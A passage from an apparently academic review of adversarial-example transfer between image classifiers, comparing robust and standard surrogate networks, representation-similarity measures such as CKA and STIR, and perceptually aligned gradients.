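*Defense That Attacks* emphasises the 13.16% and concludes that robust models are especially vulnerable to one another. However, the robust targets' clean accuracy was already 14 points lower. Robust surrogates reduced accuracy by the same number of points on robust and standard targets, so the robust targets look more vulnerable when the damage is measured as a share of clean accuracy, but not when it is measured in points.

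Comparing surrogates on a single type of target avoids this problem, because the starting accuracy is the same. Against robust targets, robust surrogates were far more successful. They left accuracies of at most 27.8%, while standard surrogates left at least 38.9%. Against standard targets, robust surrogates were better in 27 of 32 pairs, but by only 6.3 points on average. In most of the exceptions, the surrogate and target had related designs. For example, the standard DenseNet121 reduced the standard DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.5%, while the robust DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%. Closely related networks probably share brittle features that other networks lack, and a robust surrogate has lost some of these features.

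Large untargeted perturbations can also cause errors by degrading the image for any network, but results from the robust pairs give some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. Robust convolutional surrogates left other robust convolutional networks with 9.0% accuracy on average, and the one transformer target, ViT-Base, with 19.3%. With ViT-Tiny as the surrogate, ViT-Base had the lower accuracy, at 6.9%, compared with 23.8% for the convolutional targets. If the perturbations only degraded images, those from ViT-Tiny should not have been weaker against convolutional networks and stronger against ViT-Base.

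The robust models in this experiment were not very robust. The researchers trained them with a budget of 2/255, using a variant of adversarial training that saves computation by using each gradient calculation to update both the network and the perturbation. Their ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of 13.2% under a direct attack at 4/255. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) list a ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues that keeps 35.0% at the same budget, even under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. The low robustness of the surrogates in this experiment helps to explain why they did well against standard targets. Jiang and Chen also got good results against standard targets with a ResNet-50 trained at 2/255. The matrix therefore fits the rise in transfer at low robustness but provides little evidence about the fall at high robustness.

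A robust target can resist perturbations from standard surrogates and still be vulnerable to direct attack. A direct attack at 5/255 cut the robust DenseNet201's accuracy to 9.7%, while perturbations from standard surrogates at 16/255, more than three times as large, left its accuracy between 43.5% and 48.7%.

### Stronger defences and smaller budgets

The advantage against standard targets disappears with more robust surrogates and smaller attack budgets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* covers nine attacks and 181 models. The defended models all come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, and most use adversarial training or related methods. For each dataset, the researchers used undefended models and the least robust, median and most robust defended models as surrogates. The attack budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10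 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the increase in the targets' error rate, in percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Least robust defended | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Median defended | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
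| Most robust defended | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

Undefended surrogates were far better against undefended targets, while defended surrogates were better against defended ones. Djilani and colleagues found the same on ImageNet at 4/255. For most attacks, they compared a standard and a strongly robust version of the same surrogate architecture, a wide residual network called WideResNet-101-2. Against a standard ResNet-50, standard surrogates had an average advantage of 35.2 percentage points. The Ghost Networks attack, which randomly alters the surrogate at each step to imitate a collection of models, succeeded 49.4% of the time with the standard surrogate and 18.0% with the robust one.

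These results conflict with the matrix in *Defense That Attacks* on which surrogates work best against standard targets. Differences in surrogate robustness and attack budget could explain the conflict. The budget certainly matters. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, plain projected gradient descent on a robust Swin-B, a transformer, fooled standard targets 78.5% of the time at 16/255, compared with 6.2% for the same attack on a standard ResNet-50. The paper treats the 78.5% as a warning that perturbations of this size may damage content every network needs. Shared features could also explain the high rate, and targeted attacks from the same Swin-B would help distinguish between these explanations.

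Among defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, correlations between robustness and transfer ran from −0.5 to 0.5. This lack of a clear relation need not contradict the finding that transfer rises and then falls as surrogates become more robust, because the comparison had no standard surrogates and its defended ones were probably all past the peak. RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, which allows an L2 norm of up to 1.7, about 28 times the training radius of 1/16 at which Springer and colleagues found the best CIFAR-10 surrogates. Networks built to withstand perturbations as large as RobustBench's are unlikely to be slightly robust in the sense used here.

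The targets in the comparison were also all defended, so there was no reason to expect transfer to fall. In the linear example, transfer to a robust target improves as the surrogate drops brittle features that the target does not use. Once the surrogate is about as robust as the target, few such features remain, and the curve should flatten. The averages in the table look a little like this, since the least robust surrogate was the weakest against defended targets and the other two were close together. However, on CIFAR-10, the least robust surrogate was the best of the three for four of the nine attacks.

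Ten surrogates are too few to settle whether robustness correlates with transfer. For a sample of ten, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.9. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment of this size would detect it only about three times in ten. Running nine attacks does not help much, because all nine use the same ten surrogates. The result is good evidence against a near-perfect correlation, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

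### What robust models have in common

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a surrogate's training can matter more than its architecture. It reports attacks on a robust ResNet-50, using 500 images and a perturbation limit of 4/255. Perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 fooled the target on two images (0.4%). Six attacks that were more elaborate but used the same surrogate reached at most 2.2%. Robust surrogates with other architectures (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B) reached between 6.8% and 7.4% with plain projected gradient descent.

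These transfer rates are still low, averaging 5.8% across all pairs of the four robust classifiers, whereas direct attacks succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of images. Transfer attacks succeeded 10% to 32% as often as direct attacks on the same target, with a mean of about 18%. The figures suggest that adversarially trained classifiers share some weaknesses at this budget, but that most successful direct attacks probably exploit others. This is a more modest claim than the study's argument that breaching one defence may expose its whole family.

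Elaborate attacks transferred no better than simple ones between robust classifiers. OPS, an attack that transforms the input at each step, averaged 5.9%, almost the same as plain projected gradient descent. OPS had a clear advantage from a standard ResNet-50 to other standard networks, where it achieved 14.3% and the plain attack 2.8%. The researchers infer that transfer between robust classifiers comes from shared sensitivity and depends little on attack design. The results also fit Jiang and Chen's suggestion that input transformations work by averaging out gradient noise, which is low in robust networks.

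To look for this shared sensitivity directly, the researchers drew maps that label each pixel value of an image +1, −1 or 0, according to whether the loss gradient there is positive, negative or negligible. Standard classifiers gave noisy maps with weak spatial agreement, while the maps of robust classifiers concentrated on the same meaningful parts of the image. Transfer requires more than agreement about location, because two networks can be sensitive to the same pixel in opposite directions. The cosine between two such maps is a more direct test, since it is positive only if their signs tend to agree. Djilani and colleagues compared their models' raw gradients and found that those of robust targets aligned more closely with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard ones.

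*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also covers purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier, for example by blurring the image, compressing it or regenerating it with a diffusion model. Transfer was far more frequent between these defences at the same budget. Perturbations computed through one diffusion purifier defeated a range of other purifiers in 80.4% of cases at 4/255. All of these systems passed the cleaned image to the same standard ResNet-50, so a perturbation that survived cleaning could exploit the classifier's brittle features as easily as if there were no purifier. A shared classifier does not guarantee transfer, however, and weak purifiers made poor surrogates for diffusion purifiers. The 80.4% figure reflects shared weaknesses in cleaning methods and is not an estimate for adversarially trained networks.

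Robust surrogates also helped against the strongest ImageNet defences, but not enough to make the attacks reliable. Djilani and colleagues found that replacing standard surrogates with robust ones raised success on robust targets by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Against Swin-L, the most robust single network they tested, the success rate of the Ghost Networks attack rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. The best result on this target was 12.6%, from an attack that also queried the target and so did not rely on transfer alone.

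### What resistance means

A robust target may resist perturbations from standard surrogates because it withstands attacks in general, or because it does not use the features those perturbations change. If general robustness were the main cause, targets that resist direct attacks better should also resist transfer attacks better. Djilani and colleagues found almost no sign of this within one family of networks. AutoAttack succeeded 50.5% of the time against a robust ResNet-18 and 42.9% of the time against a robust WideResNet-50-2. Ten transfer attacks from standard surrogates succeeded 0.9% to 2.3% of the time against the ResNet-18 and 0.9% to 2.8% of the time against the larger network. These transfer rates could hardly fall further, but they were already this low for the ResNet-18, even though direct attacks succeeded against it about half the time.

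Further evidence comes from a defence in the same study that combines the outputs of a robust network and a standard one. It ranked second on the RobustBench leaderboard, yet several transfer attacks from standard surrogates fooled it more often than they fooled ordinary adversarially trained ResNets, which rank far lower. The researchers suggest that the standard component is responsible. If so, adding a network that uses brittle features restores a weakness that robust training had removed, even though the combination withstands direct attacks very well.

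The same thing seems to happen in reverse when a robust surrogate loses its robustness. The LGV attack first continues the surrogate's training on ordinary images at a high learning rate, saving several versions of the network along the way. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, LGV with the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate raised the error of undefended targets to 95.5%, while no other attack from that surrogate exceeded 32.8%. Against defended targets, LGV reached only 16.1%, compared with 27.8% for the best attacks. Djilani and colleagues also found that LGV's success rate against a standard ResNet-50 was nearly as high with a robust surrogate (81.3%) as with a standard one (87.4%), but that a robust surrogate gave it no consistent benefit against robust targets.

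Both teams suspect that the extra training weakens the surrogate's robustness. If so, the network starts to use brittle features again, and its perturbations become more effective against standard targets but less effective against robust ones. Neither team measured the features, and part of LGV's success may come from averaging over several versions of the network. But averaging alone would not explain why the attack is so strong against undefended targets and comparatively weak against defended ones.

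Robust targets therefore resist transfer attacks mostly because they use different features from the ones that standard surrogates lead an attacker to change. A robust surrogate reduces this mismatch, but the perturbation must still be large enough to overturn features that training has made hard to disturb. This may be why robust surrogates removed 80% of robust targets' accuracy at 16/255 in one experiment but fooled robust classifiers on only about 6% of images at 4/255 in another. The models in the 16/255 experiment were also less robust, so the larger perturbation budget cannot explain the whole difference. Varying the budget on a fixed set of robust surrogate-target pairs, with targeted attacks to limit the effect of mere disruption, would show how much of the difference it explains.

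## Comparisons of internal representations

A success rate measures how often a perturbation causes the same error in two networks, but not whether the errors have the same cause. Researchers investigate the cause by comparing the networks' representations, which are the activations of the penultimate layer. If a perturbation changes both networks' representations in a similar way, the networks probably share many of the features it alters.

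### What a changed label leaves open

The final layer scores each class by a weighted sum of these activations, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of these activations, and a large change in very few of them can be enough to change the label. Suppose the target class trails the true class by 10 points and one feature's weight is 2 higher for the target class. Raising that activation by slightly more than 5 flips the label, even if the other 2,047 activations stay the same. A targeted perturbation may therefore transfer between two networks because they share a single fragile feature or because they share hundreds.

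Label changes can still help identify which networks have similar weaknesses. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) attacked 69 ImageNet classifiers at 8/255 and scored each pair by how often perturbations from one network fooled the other, averaged over both directions. All the networks had accuracies between 79% and 83%. Basic architecture type, such as convolutional network or transformer, influenced the scores most, which fits the earlier evidence that related designs share brittle features. But the attacks were untargeted, so two networks with a high score may have made different wrong predictions, and the score does not measure how many features they share.

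### Representation-targeted attacks

Springer and colleagues designed a stricter test. They took a starting image $x_0$ and a target image $x_t$ of another class, and perturbed the starting image until the surrogate represented it like the target image:

$$\delta = \underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255}{\arg\min} \; \big\| F^{\mathrm{rep}}(x_t) - F^{\mathrm{rep}}(x_0+\delta) \big\|_2 .$$

Here $F^{\mathrm{rep}}$ is the surrogate's representation. They then fed both images to a separate target model $G$ and computed the cosine between $G^{\mathrm{rep}}(x_t)$ and $G^{\mathrm{rep}}(x_0+\delta)$. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Both vectors come from $G$, so the method does not require matching units across networks.

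The experiment used 10 target images and 990 starting images, all of different classes. Pairing every starting image with every target image gave 9,900 perturbed images for each of the ten ResNet-50 surrogates. The attack was the same as in the class-targeted sweep, except that it did not blur the gradient, because blurring made these perturbations transfer worse. The table gives average cosines for seven of the twelve target models. NASNetLarge is a convolutional network, and CCT is a compact transformer.

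| Target model | Surrogate radius 0 | Highest value (surrogate radius) | Surrogate radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 (0.1) | 0.584 |
| NASNetLarge | 0.356 | 0.541 (0.1) | 0.271 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.510 (0.5) | 0.321 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.237 (0.1) | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.206 (0.25 and 0.5) | 0.086 |
| CCT | 0.048 | 0.248 (0.5) | 0.093 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.613 (1) | 0.566 |

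Similarity rose and then fell for all twelve targets. It peaked at or near the radius where class-targeted transfer peaked. Transformers again tended to need a more robust surrogate than convolutional networks did.

Springer and colleagues infer that standard networks may share few features, so that class-targeted transfer between them depends on a slight overlap or on a few very vulnerable features. The clearest example is EfficientNetB4, which assigned 39.6% of the standard surrogate's class-targeted images to the chosen class even though its average cosine in the representation test was only 0.085. A slightly robust surrogate raised the similarity for every target, and Springer and colleagues conclude that its features overlap substantially with those of every standard network they tested.

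The conclusion about standard networks is broader than the evidence for it, because the experiment compares one standard network with twelve others but does not compare those twelve with each other. Low similarity could also occur even if a standard surrogate has the shared features. The attack may match the target image by changing brittle features instead, because they are easier to change.

The two linear features used earlier, with weight vectors at right angles and of length 1 and 0.1, show how this could happen. Suppose a standard network represents an image by both features, and an attacker uses plain gradient descent on half the squared distance to the target's representation. Each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining gap in a feature by $1 - \eta\|w\|_2^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, 30 steps leave

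$$(1-0.1)^{30} \approx 0.04 \quad \text{and} \quad (1-0.001)^{30} \approx 0.97$$

of the original gaps. The attack has almost finished changing the brittle feature and has hardly begun on the coarse one. A target model that shares only the coarse feature would barely respond, although the surrogate uses that feature too. The experiment therefore supports a more limited claim: the features that are easiest to change in a standard ResNet-50 are mostly not shared.

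### The missing baseline

Neither the ImageNet table nor its CIFAR-10 counterpart gives the cosine for unperturbed pairs. Springer and colleagues report a baseline for the class-targeted success rates, but not for these similarities. This matters because unrelated images can have quite similar representations. Suppose all representations share a common part $\mu$, and that what is particular to each image has an average squared length of $\sigma^2$ and is unrelated between images. The cosine between two unrelated images is then roughly

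$$\frac{\|\mu\|_2^2}{\|\mu\|_2^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The value is 0.5 if the two parts are equally large. Many convolutional networks have a sizeable common part simply because their penultimate-layer activations cannot be negative.

CLIP's cosine of 0.529 at radius 0 is probably mostly baseline similarity. Class-targeted attacks from the same surrogate almost never succeeded against CLIP, so the representation attack is unlikely to have moved CLIP's representations halfway to their targets. CLIP's value is higher than NASNetLarge's 0.356, but this does not show that CLIP shares more with a standard ResNet-50 than NASNetLarge does.

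Comparisons within a row are safer, because a target's baseline is the same whichever surrogate produced the perturbations. If the value at radius 0 is close to the baseline, the best surrogate closed 18% of the distance from the baseline to a cosine of 1 for CLIP, 15% for ViT, 21% for CCT and 29% for NASNetLarge. CLIP's gain is small in absolute terms, but as a share of this distance it is comparable to those of the other transformers. Even the best perturbations left most of the distance, so calling the overlap with every network "substantial" seems too strong for the transformers. The averages also depend on only ten target images, despite the 9,900 pairs.

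Some of the fall at large radii, such as the drop from 0.541 to 0.271 for NASNetLarge, could reflect weaker perturbations as well as features that the surrogate ignores. The test assumes that the surrogate represents the perturbed image much like the target image, but a strongly robust surrogate resists this kind of change, so at 16/255 the attack may stop well short of a match. The published tables list only target models and do not show how close the attack came on each surrogate. Dividing the change in the target model's representation by the change in the surrogate's would help to separate the two explanations.

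On CIFAR-10 the rise was smaller. All ten target models peaked at a surrogate radius of 0.03 or 0.05, and at radius 1 all ten were below their values for a standard surrogate. ViT rose from 0.269 to a peak of 0.375 at radius 0.03, then fell to 0.134. It peaked at no larger a radius than the convolutional networks did, which counts against the idea that transformers always need a more robust surrogate. The targets, unlike the surrogates, started from pre-trained weights, so the results may not apply to networks trained from scratch.

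### Image inversion and universality

In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) argue for versions of two claims, that robust networks resemble each other and that slightly robust networks overlap with standard ones. Either claim could be true without the other, and the paper's title and most of the later debate concern the first. Two of the paper's four authors, Springer and Kenyon, also ran the representation-targeted attacks, so the two studies are not fully independent.

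Earlier comparisons mostly used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Researchers pass the same images through two networks and collect the representations in matrices $A$ and $B$, with one row per image and each column shifted to mean zero. They then compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\|B^{\top}A\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is high when activations in the two networks vary together across the images.

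In a blog post on the work, *a better index of similarity* (2022), Haydn Jones explains why CKA can mislead. One network might detect cats by their ears and another by their tails. Photographs of cats usually show both, so the networks' activations rise and fall together and CKA is high, even though the networks use different features.

Image inversion, a technique that Ilyas and colleagues had used to study robust networks, separates such features. It starts from a seed image of a different class, say a toucan, and changes it by gradient descent until the network's representation of it resembles that of a cat photograph. Inverting the tail-detecting network produces a toucan with a cat's tail, because a tail is all that network detects. The other network, which detects ears, does not respond to this image. The objective is nearly the same as in a representation-targeted attack, but the perturbation's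 size is not tightly limited. The search does not simply reproduce the cat photograph, because it starts at the seed and follows only the gradient.

Jones and colleagues used CKA to compare nine standard ImageNet architectures. The average similarity was 0.67 on ordinary validation images but much lower on inverted images, which supports the view that standard networks rely on different features even when their representations of ordinary photographs appear similar. Similarity on inverted images increased with the networks' robustness. Jones and colleagues conclude that robust training constrains networks so strongly that different architectures tend towards a universal set of representations.

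### The 2025 re-test

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested the claim on more datasets and with more measures. They compared seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet, four on ImageNet100 (a subset with 100 classes) and seven on CIFAR-10. The L2 training radii went up to 3 on ImageNet and ImageNet100, and up to 1 on CIFAR-10. They only compared networks trained on the same data with the same radius, so their results are evidence about whether robust networks resemble each other, but not about how much they overlap with standard ones.

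The main finding also held on inverted images, where representations became more similar as the radius increased on all three datasets. Predictions on these images also agreed more often in the results for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The result does not depend on the peculiarities of CKA, because it also held with three other measures. The first rotates one set of representations to fit the other, the second compares the ten nearest neighbours of each image, and the third compares the overall shape, or topology, of the two sets.

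On ordinary images, all four measures rose with robustness on ImageNet, but only the nearest-neighbour measure correlated significantly with it on ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks varied greatly in quality, with clean accuracies at radius 1 from 57.5% to 86.1%, which could hide a trend. This was less of a problem on ImageNet100, where the networks were more even. However, the four ImageNet100 architectures give only six pairs at each radius, and their similarity was already high without robust training, which left less room for an increase.

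More surprisingly, robust networks agreed with each other on the class of ordinary ImageNet photographs less often than standard networks did, and agreement kept falling as the radius grew. Klabunde and colleagues take this as evidence against strict universality, since interchangeable networks should make nearly the same predictions.

Lower accuracy accounts for some of the fall in agreement. If two networks with 76% accuracy are right on the same images, they agree on at least 76% of all images. At 63%, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 of radius 3, that minimum drops to 63%, and any further agreement depends on the networks making the same mistakes. Differences in accuracy also limit agreement. At radius 3, the least and most accurate networks scored 53.1% and 69.7%, so they could agree on at most 83.4% of images. Klabunde and colleagues found that actual agreement was well below such limits,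 so accuracy did not prevent robust networks from agreeing more. Agreement did rise with robustness when measured relative to the range between its lowest and highest possible values, but they give this little weight because the lower limit describes an implausible case. The results rule out near-identical predictions, but they do not show that robust networks are less alike than standard ones.

The representations converged, but the predictions did not. The data did not support the explanation that averaging over all images hid large differences on the images where predictions diverged. At radius 3, three of the four measures gave higher similarity for images on which the networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed. The nearest-neighbour measure gave slightly lower similarity, by less than one neighbour in ten.

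Klabunde and colleagues then replaced the final layer of each radius-3 network and trained only the new layer, for 30 epochs on the ordinary ImageNet training set. Agreement rose above that of both the original robust networks and the standard ones, except in pairs that included the weak ResNet-18. The researchers suspect that, in normal training, the representations settle too late for the final layers to converge on similar solutions.

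The retrained networks were less accurate and lost some robustness, so better performance does not explain the extra agreement. But the new final layers were all trained the same way on clean images, whereas the original ones had learned from perturbed images. That alone might make predictions more alike. Training new final layers for the standard networks in the same way would show how much of the gain in agreement depends on robust representations.

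### Overlap between robust and standard models

The abstract of *If you've trained one you've trained them all* describes the overlap between robust and standard networks as "asymmetric". The two linear features suggest why. Inverting a robust network that uses only the coarse feature produces images containing that feature, and a standard network that uses both features will respond to it. Inverting the standard network mostly changes the brittle feature, which the robust network does not respond to.

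Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, published a closely related measure at about the same time. Their question was whether one network also ignores the differences that another ignores. For a set of images $X$, they used inversion from random noise to build a set $X'$ that a reference network $m_1$ represents almost identically. They then checked whether a second network $m_2$ does so too:

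$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2 \mid m_1) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'} \mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\, m_2(X')\big),$$

averaged over $k$ such sets. Swapping the networks can change the result, unlike with ordinary CKA. The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, where the robust ones had an L2 training radius of 1. Pairs of the same kind have two values, one for each direction.

| Reference network | Network tested | STIR | Same prediction on inverted images | CKA on ordinary images |
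|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.605, 0.562 | 52.1%, 34.7% | 0.967 |
| Robust | Robust | 0.934, 0.939 | 89.1%, 90.1% | 0.937 |
| Robust | Standard | 0.509 | 55.5% | 0.536 |
| Standard | Robust | 0.405 | 14.0% | 0.536 |

Two standard networks that differed only in their random starting weights looked almost identical under CKA but shared far fewer invariances, while two robust networks were close on both measures. This supports the idea that robust networks resemble one another, but the resemblance has limits. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks with three different robust training methods, shared invariance was mostly around 0.5, although accuracy and robustness were similar. When they searched for images that the reference network could not tell apart but the other network could, the score fell below 0.1 even for the robust pair.

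The last two rows confirm the asymmetry. The robust network agreed with the standard one on 14% of images inverted through the standard network, barely above the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. The standard network agreed with the robust one on 55.5% of images inverted through the robust network.

The standard network's scores in the first and third rows bear on the claim about slightly robust networks. Its STIR was lower when the reference was robust (0.509) than when the reference was another standard network of the same design (0.605 or 0.562), so by this measure robust training did not increase the overlap with standard networks. This need not conflict with the attacks by Springer and colleagues, because on CIFAR-10 a radius of 1 is far past their peak of 0.03 to 0.05, and their own surrogates of radius 1 also did worse than standard ones. The evidence for a special overlap at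 small radii therefore comes mainly from their representation-targeted attacks.

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, compared networks by model stitching. They joined the first layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the last layers of another and trained only a linear connection between them. Robust and standard networks could be stitched together at every depth without losing clean accuracy, but the combined network was generally not robust, even when they trained the connection on perturbed images. The main exception was a robust network's first layers joined to a standard network's last few layers.

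Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the last layers are easy to match because representations there already cluster by class, in both robust and standard networks. If so, the representation-targeted attacks are also harder to interpret. Once a target model assigns the perturbed image to the target image's class, its penultimate activations will probably resemble those of other images in that class, whether or not the surrogate uses the same detailed features. Some of the rise in cosine similarity may then be class-level transfer measured one layer earlier. This objection applies less to CLIP, which did not learn to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and CLIP's cosine similarity also rose and fell with the surrogate's radius.

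## Perceptually aligned gradients

An attack moves an image along the surrogate's gradient, so a picture of the gradient shows what the attack is likely to change. If the surrogate has perceptually aligned gradients, the changes include features that people recognise. Perhaps perturbations from slightly robust surrogates transfer well because they contain features that both networks and people use to recognise a class. This would explain the whole pattern only if gradients became more recognisable as transfer rose and less recognisable as it fell.

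### The discovery

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) first reported the effect. It displayed loss gradients as images for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into broad classes such as dogs and birds. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object, while the standard networks' gradients had no pattern a person could make out. The training radii were fairly small; on Restricted ImageNet they were 1 in L2 norm or 0.005 (about 1.3/255) in L-infinity norm.

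Tsipras and colleagues then modified test images by following the gradient that increases the loss, allowing perturbations much larger than the training radius. On a standard network this produced a noisy version of the original, while on a robust network the result often looked like an image from a different class. They argue that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes that people also ignore, which brings the remaining features closer to human vision. They call these experiments "only exploratory".

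In 2019, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used the effect to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class's images, drew a random starting image from it, and took gradient steps towards the class. The results looked like members of the class, even though the ImageNet classifier they used was only 45% accurate. Raising a single activation of the penultimate layer, instead of a class score, added one feature, such as grass or sky. The method failed with one robust classifier of horses and zebras, changing the background instead of the animal, presumably because the classifier had learned to tell the classes apart by their surroundings. A robust network's gradients therefore show the features it uses, which may not be the ones a person would choose.

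Santurkar and colleagues also produced accidental evidence about transfer. They rated their pictures by the Inception Score, which is high when a separate standard classifier makes confident and varied predictions. Their ImageNet pictures scored 259.0, ahead of the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. On a second measure, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and for which lower is better, they scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their pictures being essentially adversarial examples, which transfer. The separate classifier was probably more confident than the pictures' realism justified. If so, a robust network's gradient changes pictures in ways that other networks respond to but that don't make the pictures look more real.

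Kaur and colleagues asked whether adversarial training was necessary. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces a network $f$ with its average output over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+u)\big].$$

The underlying ResNet-50 had been trained on noisy images but not on adversarial ones. Averaging its gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step again produced recognisable objects. At $\sigma = 0.25$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the steps tended to scatter features of the class across the image, while at $\sigma = 1$ they tended to produce a single coherent object. Alignment is therefore a matter of degree, and gradients can contain recognisable fragments without producing whole objects. This fits the proposal by Springer and colleagues that many non-robust features respond to fragments of recognisable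 patterns.

### How researchers measure alignment

Most of the early evidence consists of example images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, cautioned that claims about human alignment rested mostly on visualisations and that testing them would require human subjects and a formal definition. Ganz and colleagues still judged alignment by eye because, they wrote, no quantitative measure existed. Experiments with human observers provide separate evidence.

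Srinivas and colleagues proposed one in 2023. They compared a classifier's gradient with the score of the image distribution, $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$, which is the direction in which an image becomes more probable as a member of class $y$. A diffusion model provides an estimate of the score, because it learns to remove noise from images. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the model's cleaned version of $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, then

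$$\nabla_x \log p(x,\sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

Srinivas and colleagues displayed the gradient and the score as images and used LPIPS to compare them. LPIPS measures visual similarity using the activations of AlexNet, an older network. It agrees well with people's judgements of photographs, but that agreement may not extend to images of gradients, and AlexNet is itself a standard classifier. LPIPS can rank networks consistently, but it is an indirect substitute for asking people what they see.

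### Alignment at small training radii

Gradients become recognisable well before a network becomes very robust. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at four L-infinity radii. The table gives the networks' accuracy on clean images and under ten-step projected gradient descent.

| Training radius | Clean images | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
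|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradients of all four adversarially trained networks followed the object in the image. This was true even of the network trained at 1/255, which lost no clean accuracy but had almost no robustness to attacks at 8/255. Untargeted attacks at 32/255 on the robust networks made a cat look like a dog and a truck look like a car, while the same attack on the standard network only added noise. Results were similar on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Aggarwal and colleagues judged these results by eye and did not say at which radius alignment was strongest.

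They also tested whether features learned at small radii are useful on a new dataset by evaluating networks trained on SVHN on the handwritten digits of MNIST, without further training. A standard network classified 54.0% of the digits correctly. The networks adversarially trained at radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 scored between 75.7% and 77.3%, and the one trained at 8/255 scored 69.3%. Training on random noise of matching strength instead of adversarial perturbations gave 74.7%, 72.1% and 74.3% at the three smaller radii, so most of the gain did not depend on adversarial training.

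On full-size ImageNet, the effect starts at even smaller radii. In *MAGIC*, Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues (2022) needed a classifier whose gradients could guide image editing without much loss of accuracy. They chose an L2 training radius of 0.05, where gradients already had visible structure, and found that this structure increased with the radius. Strongly robust networks were less suitable because the edited images tended to lose fine edges and details. This gives some visual support to the idea that large radii remove delicate but useful features, though the method also constrained the image in several other ways, so its output does not reflect the classifier's gradient alone.

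### The off-manifold account

Why should resistance to small perturbations make gradients recognisable? Srinivas and colleagues start from the assumption that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Most random changes to an image leave this surface. At any image, the gradient splits into a part that runs along the surface and a part at right angles to it, $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$. ("Off-manifold" has a different meaning in some accounts of transfer.)

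The first step of the argument links the gradient's direction to robustness. Small random noise $u$ changes the output by about $\nabla f \cdot u$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average squared change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2$. If the same noise keeps only its off-manifold part, $u_{\text{off}}$, the average is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|_2^2$. As the noise shrinks, therefore,

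$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f\|_2^2}.$$

A network that ignores off-manifold changes has a gradient that runs along the surface, and the reverse also holds.

Next, Srinivas and colleagues consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that knows the true probability of each class for every image. When all classes are equally common, its gradient is

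$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j).$$

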